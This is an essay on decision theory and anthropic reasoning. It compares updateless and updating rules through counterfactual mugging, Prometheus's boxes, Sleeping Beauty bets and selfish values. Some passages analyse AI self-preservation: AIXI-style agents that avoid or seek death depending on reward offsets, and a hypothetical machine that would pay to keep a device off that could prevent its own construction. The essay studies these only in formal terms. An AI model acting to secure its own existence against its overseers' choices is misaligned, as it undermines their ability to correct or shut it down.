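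Pressing also scores higher under the pseudo-Bayesian rule, by 494.5 to 5. Humanity flourishes just as often if she wouldn't press, but mostly in worlds where Omega never gives her the button, and the rule scores those worlds as zero.

Both rules recommend giving up a dollar to save humanity, but pressing the button doesn't save anyone. Her policy affects only whether she loses the dollar and in which worlds Omega gives her the button. The choice of zero point doesn't explain this recommendation either. Both policies give her the button with probability one half, so adding a constant raises both pseudo-Bayesian scores by the same amount.

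The woman is alive in all four worlds. If m depended only on whether she exists, it would be 1 in all of them, and she should not press under any of the three rules. We can make the case about never existing by supposing that Omega creates her, already holding the button, in exactly the cases where it would have given her the button. As long as she cares only about humanity and the dollar, the numbers stay the same, and she should still press under both updating rules.

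### Whether pressing is a mistake

One of Fallenstein's readers thought that pressing was correct, at least for anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, since the woman and the one-boxer both do something that costs them money and is strongly correlated with a good result. Another reader replied that we should ask which policy each of them would want to commit to beforehand. Committing to taking one box makes it likely that the box will contain the million, because the predictor uses its prediction to decide whether to put the money in. But committing to pressing the button has no effect on whether humanity survives, because Omega uses its prediction only to decide whether to hand over a box with a button on it.

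The case is closer to the smoking lesion. An agent who gives up smoking in that case, as the simplest form of EDT recommends, would also press the button, because learning that she had pressed it would be excellent news about humanity.

Fallenstein concluded that updating is hopeless as a general method for making decisions when an agent's choice can affect whether she exists, and recommended the updateless rule instead. In ordinary problems, where choices matter only through what they cause, the two methods recommend the same actions. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends updating. It addresses readers who find EDT persuasive in ordinary decisions and standard principles for learning from one's own existence persuasive when no decision is involved, but run into trouble when they combine the two. Someone who keeps both must accept that she should press the button. The button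 case is therefore a strong objection only for people who are more confident that pressing is a mistake than they are in either EDT or those principles.

Fallenstein also considered a partial form of updating, in which the agent rules out a world only if she wouldn't exist there under any policy. In the button case, she gets the button in each of the four worlds under one policy or the other, so she would rule out none of them and wouldn't press the button.

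Fallenstein rejected this rule as ad hoc, partly because its advice can depend on which actions are available. Suppose that Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it creates a woman and asks her for $100. On heads, it doesn't create her, but if it predicts that she would have paid, it gives $10,000 to a hospital she would have cared about. She values a dollar for the hospital as much as a dollar of her own. She doesn't exist in the heads world whatever her policy, so the rule tells her to ignore that world, and she refuses to pay.

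Now she has a third option, which is to sing. Omega tells her that on heads it would have created her if it had predicted she would sing. She doesn't want to sing, but there is now a policy under which she exists on heads. The rule therefore counts that world, including the hospital's $10,000, and she pays, so an option she would never take has changed her choice between the other two.

### Indifference as a preference

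One could defend the pseudo-Bayesian rule, which has so far looked like a faulty way to calculate, as an accurate description of what some agents want. In a comment on Fallenstein's toy theory, a reader called drnickbone proposed sorting outcomes into four kinds, by whether they are good or bad and whether they happen in the decider's own world. A good outcome in her own world is best and a bad one there is worst. Outcomes in any other world fall in between, and she doesn't care whether they are good or bad.

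In Fallenstein's version of the counterfactual mugging, the only reason to choose destruction on heads is what would have happened on tails. An agent with drnickbone's utilities doesn't care about the tails world, so she saves humanity in her own. She can follow the updateless rule and still act as if she had updated. The reader concluded that updateless theories don't solve the counterfactual mugging by themselves, because the answer depends on the utility function.

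Fallenstein replied that a decision theory doesn't have to tell people what to value. If someone doesn't care about worlds in which she isn't the one deciding, the updateless rule should use her utilities as they are. But Fallenstein doubted that many people have such utilities. An agent who did would be indifferent even to a woman whose memories matched hers exactly until five seconds ago, when Omega didn't give that woman the button.

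Fallenstein also tried to imagine being an l-zombie whose answers affected the real world, and decided that its values would still include what happened there. This is better taken as an existing person's judgement about worlds without her, because an l-zombie has no feelings to report, and probably no wants. The woman who wants her village to have a well makes the same kind of judgement.

The defence works for anyone who is truly indifferent among the worlds without her, but she no longer needs a special rule. She can give all those worlds the same utility, n, and apply the updateless rule. She still has to say how n compares with the utilities of the worlds that contain her. In the choice between A and B, that means saying whether n is above or below 1, which her indifference doesn't determine.

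### Caring less about worlds without oneself

Wei Dai asked whether an agent could care somewhat less about worlds in which she doesn't exist without being indifferent to them. The example was a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $100 on tails and would have paid only $101 on heads. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying has an expected value of 50 cents. Wei Dai suggested that someone who cared a little less about the heads world would refuse.

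To put this suggestion into numbers, suppose the agent multiplies the utility of every world without her (or without the version of her who has to decide) by a weight k between 0 and 1. If k is 0, she follows the pseudo-Bayesian rule, and if k is 1, she follows the updateless rule. When the prize is $101 and the payment is $100, she pays Omega if k × ½ × $101 is more than ½ × $100, so k has to be above about 0.99. With the usual prize of $10,000, k only has to be above 0.01. Many people would find this attractive, since they feel somewhat inclined to pay when the prize is huge, but not when it is only a dollar more than the payment.

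The weighted rule is still sensitive to the zero point. If a policy gives the agent a probability q of existing, adding a constant c to every utility raises the policy's score by c × (q + k(1 − q)). This increase is the same for every policy only if k is 1 or q is the same for every policy. In the choice between A and B, with never existing worth 0 and a weight k of one half, A scores 1.8 and B scores 1.0. Subtracting 5 from every utility, including that of never existing, changes the scores to −2.95 for A and −1.75 for B, so the rule now favors B.

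She could fix this by choosing a reference outcome and applying the weight only to how far each world is above or below it. The zero point would then no longer be arbitrary, but she would have to justify her choice of reference outcome, which is much the same problem as deciding what never existing is worth.

The weighted rule also does badly in the button case. Pressing scores 494.5 + 5k and not pressing scores 5 + 495k, so she presses unless k is above about 0.999. Someone who cares 99% as much about the worlds in which she doesn't have the button as about those in which she does would still pay a dollar for nothing, because even 1% of the value of a flourishing humanity is worth far more to her than the dollar.

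Wei Dai also mentioned splitting the utility function into two parts. The part that concerns other people would never change in response to evidence, while the part that concerns the agent herself would. This handles the button well. Humanity's fate belongs to the first part and has the same expected value whatever she does. The dollar belongs to the second part, and she would lose it by pressing, so she doesn't press. But A and B differ only in her own chances and her own life, so only the second part affects her choice between them. If that part uses the naive rule, she picks B, and if it uses the pseudo-Bayesian rule, her choice again depends on the zero point.

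### The same problem with death

Researchers have found that how idealised learning agents treat death also depends on a zero point. The best-known such agent, AIXI, considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and chooses the actions with the greatest expected reward. The probabilities in its hypotheses can add up to less than one. For example, it might give a total probability of 0.9 to everything it could observe next. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die and observe nothing more.

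AIXI's standard formula adds up rewards only over observations the agent might make, so the missing probability contributes nothing. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. If all rewards are zero or above, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death, provided some action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it seeks certain death whenever it can. Subtracting 1 from every reward in a range from 0 to 1 can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a self-destructive one. The woman's choice between A and B changes in the same way under the pseudo-Bayesian rule, with never existing in place of death.

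*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent repeats one of two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the agent dies before receiving it. Successive rewards are weighted ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If death counts as zero reward, repeating the safe action is worth 1 and repeating the risky one is worth ⅔.

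Wyeth and Hutter discuss other ways to treat the missing probability. The agent could rescale the remaining probabilities so they add up to one, as the naive rule does. It could also treat the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next, and value each action by assigning that probability to the worst possible continuation. In this example, the worst continuation yields 1 at every step, because no action ever yields less.

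| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe action | Risky action | Safe, with 1 less per step | Risky, with 1 less per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death pays nothing | 1 | ⅔ | 0 | ⅓ |
| Rescale the rest | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Assume the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | ⅓ |

Only the agent that assigns death a reward of zero changes its choice when every reward falls by 1. Rescaling is consistent but ignores the risk of death. The worst-case method is consistent because the value of the worst continuation falls by the same amount as every other, but it doesn't treat the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death, though they add that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

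They also extend AIXI so that its designer can give a utility to every possible history, including those that stop. Adding a constant to all these utilities then changes nothing, as with the updateless rule. The designer must also give a utility to the empty history, which stops before its first step and is the nearest thing in this framework to never existing.

Martin and colleagues show that because AIXI treats its own survival as evidence, its estimate of its chance of dying next tends towards zero as it goes on living, even if its surroundings are dangerous. It never observes its own death, the one event that would count as evidence of danger. But if it always stays away from a cliff, it learns nothing about whether jumping off would kill it, and may go on believing that it would.

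### Measuring from the worlds without the agent

If the trouble comes from an arbitrary zero point, one solution is to choose a zero point that isn't arbitrary. Stuart Armstrong does this in *Acausal trade barriers*, a proposal for stopping AIs from cooperating with others that they can't affect. Let p be an AI's original utility function and X the event that turns it on. Armstrong replaces p with

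p′ = p − E(p | not X)

The subtracted term is the expected utility of the worlds in which nobody ever turns the AI on. If we add a constant to p, the constant appears in both terms and cancels. After the subtraction, never existing has an average utility of zero by definition.

This works well for the choice between A and B. The two lives are worth 2 − n and 10 − n relative to never existing. The pseudo-Bayesian rule then scores A at 0.9 × (2 − n) and B at 0.1 × (10 − n). A scores higher if n is below 1, which is the same condition as under the updateless rule.

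A reader of Armstrong's post worried that scoring non-existence as zero would distort how an agent behaves when death is likely. The reader's example was a Harry Potter who accepts a greater risk of dying to keep his parents safe, because he wants them to be safe whether or not he is alive. Suppose a mother is certain to save her children from a fire if she goes in, but has a 90% chance of dying. Their survival is worth 10 to her whether or not she lives, and staying outside while they die is worth 2. She should go in. But if she scores every outcome in which she dies as zero, the rescue is worth only 0.1 × 10 = 1, so she should stay outside.

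Armstrong answered that the condition in the formula is that nobody creates the agent, not that the agent is dead. Once the agent exists, everything afterwards counts in full, including what happens after its death. This is a good answer to the objection about death. In the mother's case, the formula would subtract the same number from both options, so she would still go in.

But a similar objection applies to never existing. Suppose the woman who cares about her village is almost certain to exist, and a predictor will dig the well if it expects her to help a neighbouring village in return. It will do this even if nobody ever creates her. Helping has no downside for her. If she would help, the village gets its well in every world, so her utility is 10 if she exists and 7 if she doesn't. If she wouldn't, the utilities are 4 and 0. By her own ranking, helping is better whether or not she exists.

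Armstrong's formula gives the opposite answer. Helping scores 10 − 7 = 3 and not helping scores 4 − 0 = 4, because the formula subtracts whatever her policy achieves in worlds without her. An engineer might want an AI to ignore such achievements, but the woman wants her village to have a well even if she never exists.

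## Caring about oneself without counting one's existence as evidence

To fill in the village table, the woman had to know which person in each world was her. That is easy for someone who already exists. But an updateless agent judges her policies as if she had observed nothing, and so as if she didn't yet know who she was. Even a complete description of a possible world and every villager in it wouldn't tell her which villager she is. It is therefore unclear what she could mean by preferring that "I" exist.

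Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexical, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. A preference is indexical if stating it fully requires such a word. UDT can't represent these preferences, because its utility function ranks whole worlds. Wei Dai listed this among the theory's open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), since humans seem to have indexical values. The problem also arises in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), which tries to work out which preferences physical structures have. If a utility function applies to the whole history of the world, a structure can't have a preference about its own happiness without also having one about the happiness of identical structures.

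### Three designs for a selfish agent

In an earlier post, *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends on its own perceptions, as AIXI's depends on the rewards it receives.
- Its utility depends on the state of the world, and its designer writes a detailed description of the agent into its utility function when creating it.
- It starts out caring about everyone. After each observation, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

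Suppose someone is about to copy an agent that cares only about its own perceptions. Afterwards, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent hopes the chooser will pick the two units, since the agent could end up as either copy. But the chooser will perceive only its own pleasure, so it will take the one unit. The original agent would therefore want to turn itself into a different kind of agent first. The agent whose concern narrows has the same problem once the two copies have seen different things. Wei Dai adds that both designs refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging.

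The agent with a fixed description avoids this inconsistency because its utility function never changes. But people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so this design doesn't explain human selfishness. Wei Dai thinks it's plausible that we have one of the inconsistent designs, or once had one and have since changed ourselves.

A person who discovers that her concern has narrowed to herself could freeze her present values by adopting a fixed description of the person she now cares about, as an AI with the narrowing design would. Or she could decide that the narrowing was a mistake and rewind her values to what they were before. If she rewinds them past her first observation, she cares about everyone again. Wei Dai doesn't say which she should do. If the woman at Prometheus's boxes froze her values, she would keep a special preference for worlds that contain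 her. If she rewound them, she would want to have existed only for the sake of something else, such as the village well.

### Describing a person and pointing at one

Vladimir Nesov replied that selfishness in the usual sense is concern for a particular individual's welfare, including in worlds that never came about. An agent that isn't that individual could consistently have this concern. The guardian angel imagined by philosophers who defend comparativism is such an agent. Before observing anything, the angel can use a description of the woman to rank every world by how things go for her.

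Wei Dai answered that the puzzle was how people come to care more about themselves when they start life without such a description. One suggestion was that a brain needs only a way of pointing to its owner, so its goals could concern whoever has that brain. A file offset, the number a computer uses to locate where some data begins, works similarly. It leads to the right data only on the computer that stores it, but it still works if somebody moves the whole computer to another room.

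Describing and pointing give different results when there are two copies. Suppose Prometheus has two identical rooms and one blueprint, which he can use once or twice:

| | A woman of this design exists | The woman in the left room exists |
|---|---|---|
| He fills only the left room | Yes | Yes |
| He fills only the right room | Yes | No |
| He fills both | Yes | Yes |

He fills both rooms, and the woman in the left one thinks "I'm glad I exist". If she means that she is glad a woman of her design exists, she should be equally glad about all three worlds. If she means herself, she never exists in the world where only the right room is filled, even though someone in that world would think exactly the same thought.

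A longer description doesn't solve the problem. Prometheus builds both women from the same blueprint, so if he writes "the woman in the left room" into its utility function, the woman on the right will care about her neighbour instead of herself. If he writes "me", each woman will care about herself, but the two will rank the worlds differently although nothing inside them differs. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) compares such agents to two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country right or wrong".

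An updateless agent can easily prefer that a woman of a certain design exists, because that claim is either true or false in each world. The claim "I exist" has no truth value in a world until someone specifies who is thinking it.

### What the copies would pay

Armstrong uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, a standard puzzle about probability, to show that this difference affects how people should bet. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The puzzle is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. "Halfers" say one half, because she always knew that she would wake and so has learned nothing. "Thirders" say one third, because she could be in any of three situations that feel the same to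 her, and the coin landed heads in only one of them.

In another version, nobody exists before the coin toss. A machine tosses the coin and creates one woman on heads, or two identical women in separate rooms on tails. Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for these problems, and asks instead what price x, in pounds, each woman should pay for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. Everyone the machine creates gets the same offer, and because they reason identically, they all buy or all refuse.

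A woman who wants the highest total welfare counts the gain twice on tails, because two women each receive it. Her expected gain from a policy of buying is ½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x), or 1 − 1.5x. She should therefore pay up to £2/3. Someone devoted to a single cause, such as making paperclips, pays the same, since on tails the cause receives both women's winnings.

A woman who wants the highest average welfare among the copies counts the gain only once. Her expected gain is ½(1 − x) + ½(−x), or ½ − x, so she should pay up to £1/2. This price depends on whose welfare she averages. If she also includes eight people outside the experiment, it rises to about 64p, and as the number of outsiders grows, it approaches £2/3.

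A selfish woman's price depends on what she thinks of a world that contains only her copy. Armstrong calls the possible women Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, either of them might be the one who exists, with probability ¼ each. If Beauty is "psychologically" selfish, she cares about whoever exists on heads, since that woman has exactly her mind, and only about herself on tails. Her sums are then the same as for the average, and she pays up to £1/2. If she is "physically" selfish, she gives no weight to what happens to Snow White:

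¼(−x) + ¼(0) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

She therefore pays up to £2/3. The physically selfish woman and the woman who cares about everyone bet like thirders, while the psychologically selfish woman bets like a halfer, and none of them had to decide how likely heads was.

*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a post by the LessWrong user Beluga, argues that selfish agents should pay up to two thirds. Suppose a gnome waits in each room before the toss and wants only what is good for any human who appears there. Each gnome is certain to see a human if the coin lands tails but has only a one-half chance if it lands heads. A gnome who sees a human should therefore put the probability of tails at two thirds and advise the human to pay up to that much. This is good advice for a physically selfish woman. A psychologically selfish woman could object that her gnome ignores the human next door,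 whom she would care about if the coin had landed heads.

Armstrong's prices also depend on assumptions about how copies should choose. For the women who care about a total or an average, Armstrong need only imagine an earlier Beauty who knows that someone may copy her and commits the copies to a policy. Where no such person existed, Armstrong assumes that the problem's history doesn't affect the right choice. Selfish copies disagree about who should gain, so an earlier Beauty can't commit them in this way. For them, Armstrong assumes that two problems with the same possible joint decisions and the same utilities call for the same choice. A causal decision theorist could reject this, because one copy's decision doesn't cause the other's.

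The physically selfish sum also includes a world in which the woman never exists. Armstrong is unsure whether anyone can reason from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides even her own existence. The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose imagined people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. The utility of that world doesn't affect the bet. If Beauty assigns it n instead of 0, the totals for buying and refusing both rise by n/4, and her price stays at £2/3. Her price for the coupon therefore doesn't show whether she would rather exist.

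### Wanting more copies

To see what each kind of value implies about that, suppose any woman the machine creates has a life worth 10, and Beauty is comparing four worlds. For the selfish versions of her, n is the utility of a world with nobody she cares about. The averaging version counts only the copies.

| Beauty's values | Nobody | Only Beauty | Only Snow White | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
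| Average welfare | 0 ÷ 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Psychologically selfish | n | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Physically selfish | n | 10 | n | 10 |

If Beauty wants the highest total, she wants as many copies as possible, as long as their lives are good. If she wants the highest average, she welcomes a new copy only if its life will be better than the current average. For example, if her life is worth 10 and she is the only one, adding a copy with a life worth 6 would raise the total from 10 to 16 but lower the average from 10 to 8. If she cares only about paperclips, she wants as many copies as will help make them, regardless of how the copies feel.

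A selfish Beauty gains nothing from a second copy of either kind. If she is psychologically selfish and n is below 10, she wants at least one of herself and Snow White to exist and doesn't mind which. If she is physically selfish, a world with only Snow White is no better for her than an empty one. If Prometheus told her that he had nearly used a duplicate of her blueprint instead, she would feel that she had come close to never existing if she were physically selfish, but wouldn't care if she were psychologically selfish.

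The woman who would fill the world with copies and the woman who cares about only one of them both pay £2/3 for the coupon. How much an agent pays is therefore a poor guide to what she wants to exist.

Armstrong thinks we should decide which kind of selfishness is right by starting from preferences and inferring from them a useful idea of who counts as the same person. Wei Dai asked in 2023 where those preferences should come from. *How to not do decision theory backwards*, a 2026 essay by Anthony DiGiovanni, argues for the opposite order. Supporters of FDT often say that a decision-maker is the algorithm that all her copies share. On that view, "I exist" means only that something runs the algorithm, so the difference between Beauty and Snow White disappears. DiGiovanni replies that he seems to be a human rather than an algorithm. He accepts that there may be good independent arguments for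 the algorithmic view, but thinks we shouldn't adopt it because it gives attractive answers in cases about copies. If he is right, Beauty must work out what she is before she can know whether Snow White's existence would have been as good as her own.

Armstrong also suspects that selfishness is unstable, because agents who can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so. In the discussion of Wei Dai's 2023 post, one reader argued that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and that not doing so is irrational, like planning to save money next year and then spending it. This argument is persuasive for someone who is about to be copied and could turn out to be either copy, but less persuasive for the two women in the machine's rooms, because neither of them existed early enough to make the commitment.

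### Updating on one's own existence

Under Armstrong's method, the women judge the bet by the probabilities from before the toss. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an agent may treat her own existence and circumstances as evidence about which world she is in, and then follow EDT. The best-known objection is that such an agent will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

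On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. With even odds, it is worth $1.50. At each waking, she can take another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she is a thirder, she now thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. If she also follows EDT, she expects to make the same choice on both days, so she doubles the winnings on tails:

⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × 2 × $6 = about $1.67

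She accepts both bets. On heads she wins $17 and loses $19, and on tails she loses $14 and wins $12. Either way, she loses $2 overall. Critics say she has counted the second waking twice, first by treating tails as more likely because of it and then by counting its winnings.

DiGiovanni points out that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she has to choose on waking with the beliefs she has then, which make the second bet a good one. The loss is certain only from the point of view she had on Sunday, which she no longer has. He sees no reason for her to give weight to a world that she thinks may not exist just because it was once as likely as the other.

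More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfers and objects that a thirder who follows EDT accepts a guaranteed loss. But it concedes that a halfer who follows CDT would take a losing game, and concludes that CDT is the wrong theory for the problem. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) finds that if Beauty maximises the growth rate of her wealth instead of her expected payoff, she bets consistently before and after she falls asleep, and nobody can make a Dutch book against her.

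*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports the thirders with the example of a visitor, Prince Probability, who meets Beauty while she is awake and lowers his probability of heads to one third. The Prince clearly learns something, since he might have found her asleep. It is harder to say whether Beauty learns the same thing, because she could never have observed herself sleeping. It is even harder to say for the women in the machine's rooms, because none of them could have observed that she was never created.

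DiGiovanni's own argument for updating depends on how likely one was to exist. One answer is that a person was certain to exist in any world with the right conditions for her existence. Another is that her existence was more likely the more observers the world contained. If there is one woman on heads and two on tails, the first answer leaves the probability of heads at one half and the second lowers it to one third. The argument also treats "I" as a first-person perspective that could have belonged to any observer in a world. A reader complained that he gives no reason to prefer this to the view that each person was bound to be the person she is. DiGiovanni says that view has some merit and claims only that his own is a plausible alternative.

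He also argues that refusing to update can cost a selfish agent money. Ten people close their eyes and enter a room. God tosses a fair coin and gives a red jacket to one of them at random if it lands heads, or to all of them if it lands tails. Anyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A woman sees that her jacket is red but can't see the others. Suppose she rules out only worlds in which nobody has her evidence. Somebody wears red in both worlds, so she leaves the probability of heads at one half, values the bet at $2 and accepts. But before the toss, she had only a 1 in 20 chance of winning the $5 and a 1 in 2 chance of losing the $1, so her policy loses 25 cents on average. If she had updated on being one of the people in red, she would have put the probability of heads at 1 in 11 and refused.

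This is a good objection to ruling out so few worlds, but it does not refute UDT. A UDT agent with a fixed description of herself can judge the policy from before the toss, because she was already there when God tossed the coin. She sees the 25-cent loss and refuses. If God had created only the people who wear red, a physically selfish woman would still refuse, while a psychologically selfish one would accept, since on heads she would care about whoever God created.

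DiGiovanni also objects to using bets to choose beliefs. If she should update when she is selfish but not when she is altruistic, then her belief about how the coin landed depends on whom she cares about. He can think of no other subject on which beliefs should work this way. Armstrong avoids this objection by letting values determine the price directly, without deriving any belief about the coin from them.

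### Agents who would stop updating

Wei Dai raised a different objection in reply to DiGiovanni's essay. Suppose an agent expects that her future self will update, or will care only about herself, and will therefore act against her present preferences. She doesn't want to fix every later choice now, because her future self will be better informed. Instead, she should change herself, if she can, so that she no longer updates or has indexical values. Agents who can do this will tend to do it, so in the long run most agents will have stopped updating. If updating is correct, it seems strange that so few agents would do it.

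*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats related questions more formally, sketching conditions under which agents who follow various versions of UDT keep their properties over time.

DiGiovanni accepts that the agent should change herself, but says she should keep the probabilities she has when she does. Those probabilities already reflect everything she has learned. Most later agents won't update because earlier ones bound them not to, but nobody has bound her.

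Wei Dai doubted that she could stop there. When the day comes, she might think that she would have made the same resolution at fifteen if she had known about UDT, and that it was only an accident that she hadn't. She might then ask why she shouldn't act as if she had, and go back to the probabilities she held at fifteen. DiGiovanni answered that this would correct a mistake only from her point of view at fifteen, not from her later one.

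His answer is particularly strong when the evidence is her own existence. Nobody can change herself before she exists, so every agent who decides to stop updating already knows that she exists. If she goes back to what she believed at fifteen, or at five, there is an earlier self who might have made the resolution. If she goes back to before her first observation, there is no earlier self whose plan she would be carrying out.

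A defender of UDT can reply that the theory doesn't need an earlier self, because the right policy is the one that looks best before one has any evidence. DiGiovanni says he can't show that this principle is wrong, though he sees no reason to accept it. But someone who accepts it can't justify it by saying she would have chosen it for herself before she existed.

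## Choosing when one's creation depended on the predicted choice

Under an updateless theory, the woman at Prometheus's boxes should carry out the plan that would have looked best before she existed, even though she could not have made plans then. In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, the LessWrong user HonoreDB designed the problem so that following this plan costs her money and seems to gain her nothing.

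Prometheus created the agent because he expected her to take only Box B and leave the $100 in the other box. He was neither all-knowing nor particularly benevolent. Omega tells her this and offers her the boxes. She plays only once, and her choice has no other consequences.

Prometheus's prediction affected only whether the woman would exist. He won't punish her for proving him wrong, and the money doesn't depend on his prediction, since both boxes are full for everyone who gets to choose. In the discussion below the essay, someone suggested imagining that Box B contains the woman herself as well as $100, so that she doesn't exist if she would take both boxes.

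### What each theory treats as settled

Let V be the value to her, in dollars, of existing measured against never existing, leaving out the money in the boxes.

A CDT agent treats Prometheus's decision as settled, because nothing she does now can affect it. She compares V + $200 for taking both boxes with V + $100 for taking one. V appears in both sums, so its size makes no difference, and she takes both boxes.

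An EDT agent who updates on her own existence also takes both boxes. Her choice would normally be evidence about what Prometheus predicted, but Omega has already told her the prediction. If she takes both boxes, she learns only that Prometheus made one of his rare mistakes. She assigns probability 1 to her existence whichever choice she makes.

A UDT agent doesn't treat her existence as settled. *Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the reader to imagine being a program that receives a string containing all its memories and sensory data and has to choose an output. Omega's story is part of the woman's string. She uses it to identify the question she is answering, but not to rule out the worlds in which Prometheus filed her blueprint away. She considers what would happen across all the worlds if her program answered "only Box B" to this string. In some of those worlds, her program's answer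 determines whether anyone ever receives the string.

An FDT agent reasons in much the same way if Prometheus's prediction depends on the output of her decision function. If he had instead relied only on a gene correlated with taking one box, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to treat the case like the smoking lesion. His choice to create her would not have depended on her reasoning, so she would take both boxes.

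### Working out the best policy

Suppose that Prometheus predicts correctly with probability p. He then creates a woman who would take one box with probability p, and a woman who would take both with probability 1 − p. If never existing counts as 0, the two policies are worth:

- Take only Box B: p × (V + 100)
- Take both: (1 − p) × (V + 200)

Subtracting the second amount from the first and collecting the terms in V shows that taking one box is the better policy when

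(2p − 1)V > 200 − 300p

If Prometheus is right 55% of the time, the condition becomes 0.1V > 35, so V has to be more than $350. If he is right 99% of the time, it becomes 0.98V > −97, so V only has to be more than about −$99. If he does no better than a coin toss, she should take both boxes however much she values existing. Scoring never existing as 0 doesn't affect the result here because V is a difference between two outcomes.

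Taking one box can be worth more than taking both even to a woman with a negative V. Suppose V is −$50, so that she would rather never exist than exist without the money. With $100 from Box B, existing is worth $50 more to her than never existing. At p = 0.99, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $50 = $49.50. Taking both is worth only 0.01 × $150 = $1.50, because Prometheus hardly ever creates a woman who would take both.

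This result depends on the money counting only if he creates her. Suppose instead that he pays her village whatever she would have taken, even if he doesn't create her, and that she values the village's money as much as her own. Taking one box then costs $100 either way and raises her chance of existing by 2p − 1, so V has to be more than 100 ÷ (2p − 1) for one box to be the better choice.

| Prometheus's accuracy | V must exceed, if the money counts only if she exists | V must exceed, if the money counts either way |
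|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $350 | $1,000 |
| 0.60 | $100 | $500 |
| 2/3 | $0 | $300 |
| 0.90 | −$87.50 | $125 |
| 0.99 | about −$99 | about $102 |

The calculation also assumes that Prometheus is equally good at recognising people who would take one box and people who would take both. If he created 99% of each group, he would still be right about nearly all the one-boxers, but her policy wouldn't affect her chance of existing, so she should take both boxes.

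Finally, the calculation leaves out everyone else. One reader of *You're in Newcomb's Box* remarked that total utilitarians should want to take one box and average utilitarians should want to take both. If everyone in the pile follows the same policy, taking one box results in more people, while taking both results in fewer people, each with an extra $100. The remark is right if their lives are good and the average includes only the people Prometheus creates.

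Another reader thought that UDT recommends taking both boxes. This reader understood the theory to add up the utilities of all the copies of an agent who face a decision. Copies whom Prometheus never created don't face it and won't exist whatever the agent chooses, so the reader concluded that the copies who do exist might as well have $200 each. This reasoning mistakenly holds the set of created copies fixed while changing the policy that Prometheus uses to select them. The reader later saw that the set might depend on the policy, but still suspected that never existing is different from an ordinary loss.

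A woman with only a conditional preference, however, has no value of V to put into the formula, so she should take both boxes. By contrast, a woman whose V is exactly zero thinks existing without the money is just as good as never existing. At p = 0.99, taking one box is worth $99 to her and taking both is worth $2.

### A test for wanting to have been born

A LessWrong commenter proposed using choices like this to find out whether an agent would prefer to have been born. The tester convinces an agent that follows timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, that its creator made it because it would probably make paperclips. If the agent values its existence, it will make paperclips. The commenter didn't think a causal agent has anything that can be called a preference to have been born.

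The claim about causal agents is too strong. Suppose an engineer gives the same utility function to two machines, one following CDT and the other FDT. The function assigns 10 to worlds in which somebody builds the machine and 0 to the rest, and subtracts 1 if the machine spends its time making paperclips. When both hear the story about their creator, the FDT machine makes paperclips and the CDT machine doesn't. Yet both rank worlds that contain them above worlds that don't, and by the same amount.

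The CDT machine prefers to have existed, but it doesn't act on that preference because it sees no way to affect whether somebody built it. If it came to believe that a device could reach into the past and stop its construction, it would give something up to keep the device switched off. Its preference is like a person's preference for fine weather yesterday, which rarely affects what the person does today.

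An agent can also pass the test without wanting to exist. Prometheus creates anyone he expects to take only Box B, whatever the reason. One woman might take only that box because she values her existence, another because she thinks taking both is greedy, and a third because she always takes the box on the right. If nearly everyone he created takes one box, that reflects his preferences, just as a basketball team's height reflects its coach's preference for tall players.

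A single choice therefore can't distinguish a want from a policy that Prometheus happened to select, but a series of choices might. Suppose an experimenter asks the women what they would do if Prometheus had been more or less accurate. The woman who always takes the box on the right gives the same answer every time. An updateless woman who values existing at $200 would take one box at p = 0.99 and both at p = 0.55. If another updateless woman takes one box at p = 0.60 and both at p = 0.55, she must value existing at between $100 and $350.

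The test works as intended only if Prometheus's accuracy is fairly low. At p = 0.99, taking one box shows only that V is above −$99, so a woman could pass the test even if she would rather never exist than exist without the money. To show that V is positive, she has to take one box when Prometheus is right no more than two thirds of the time.

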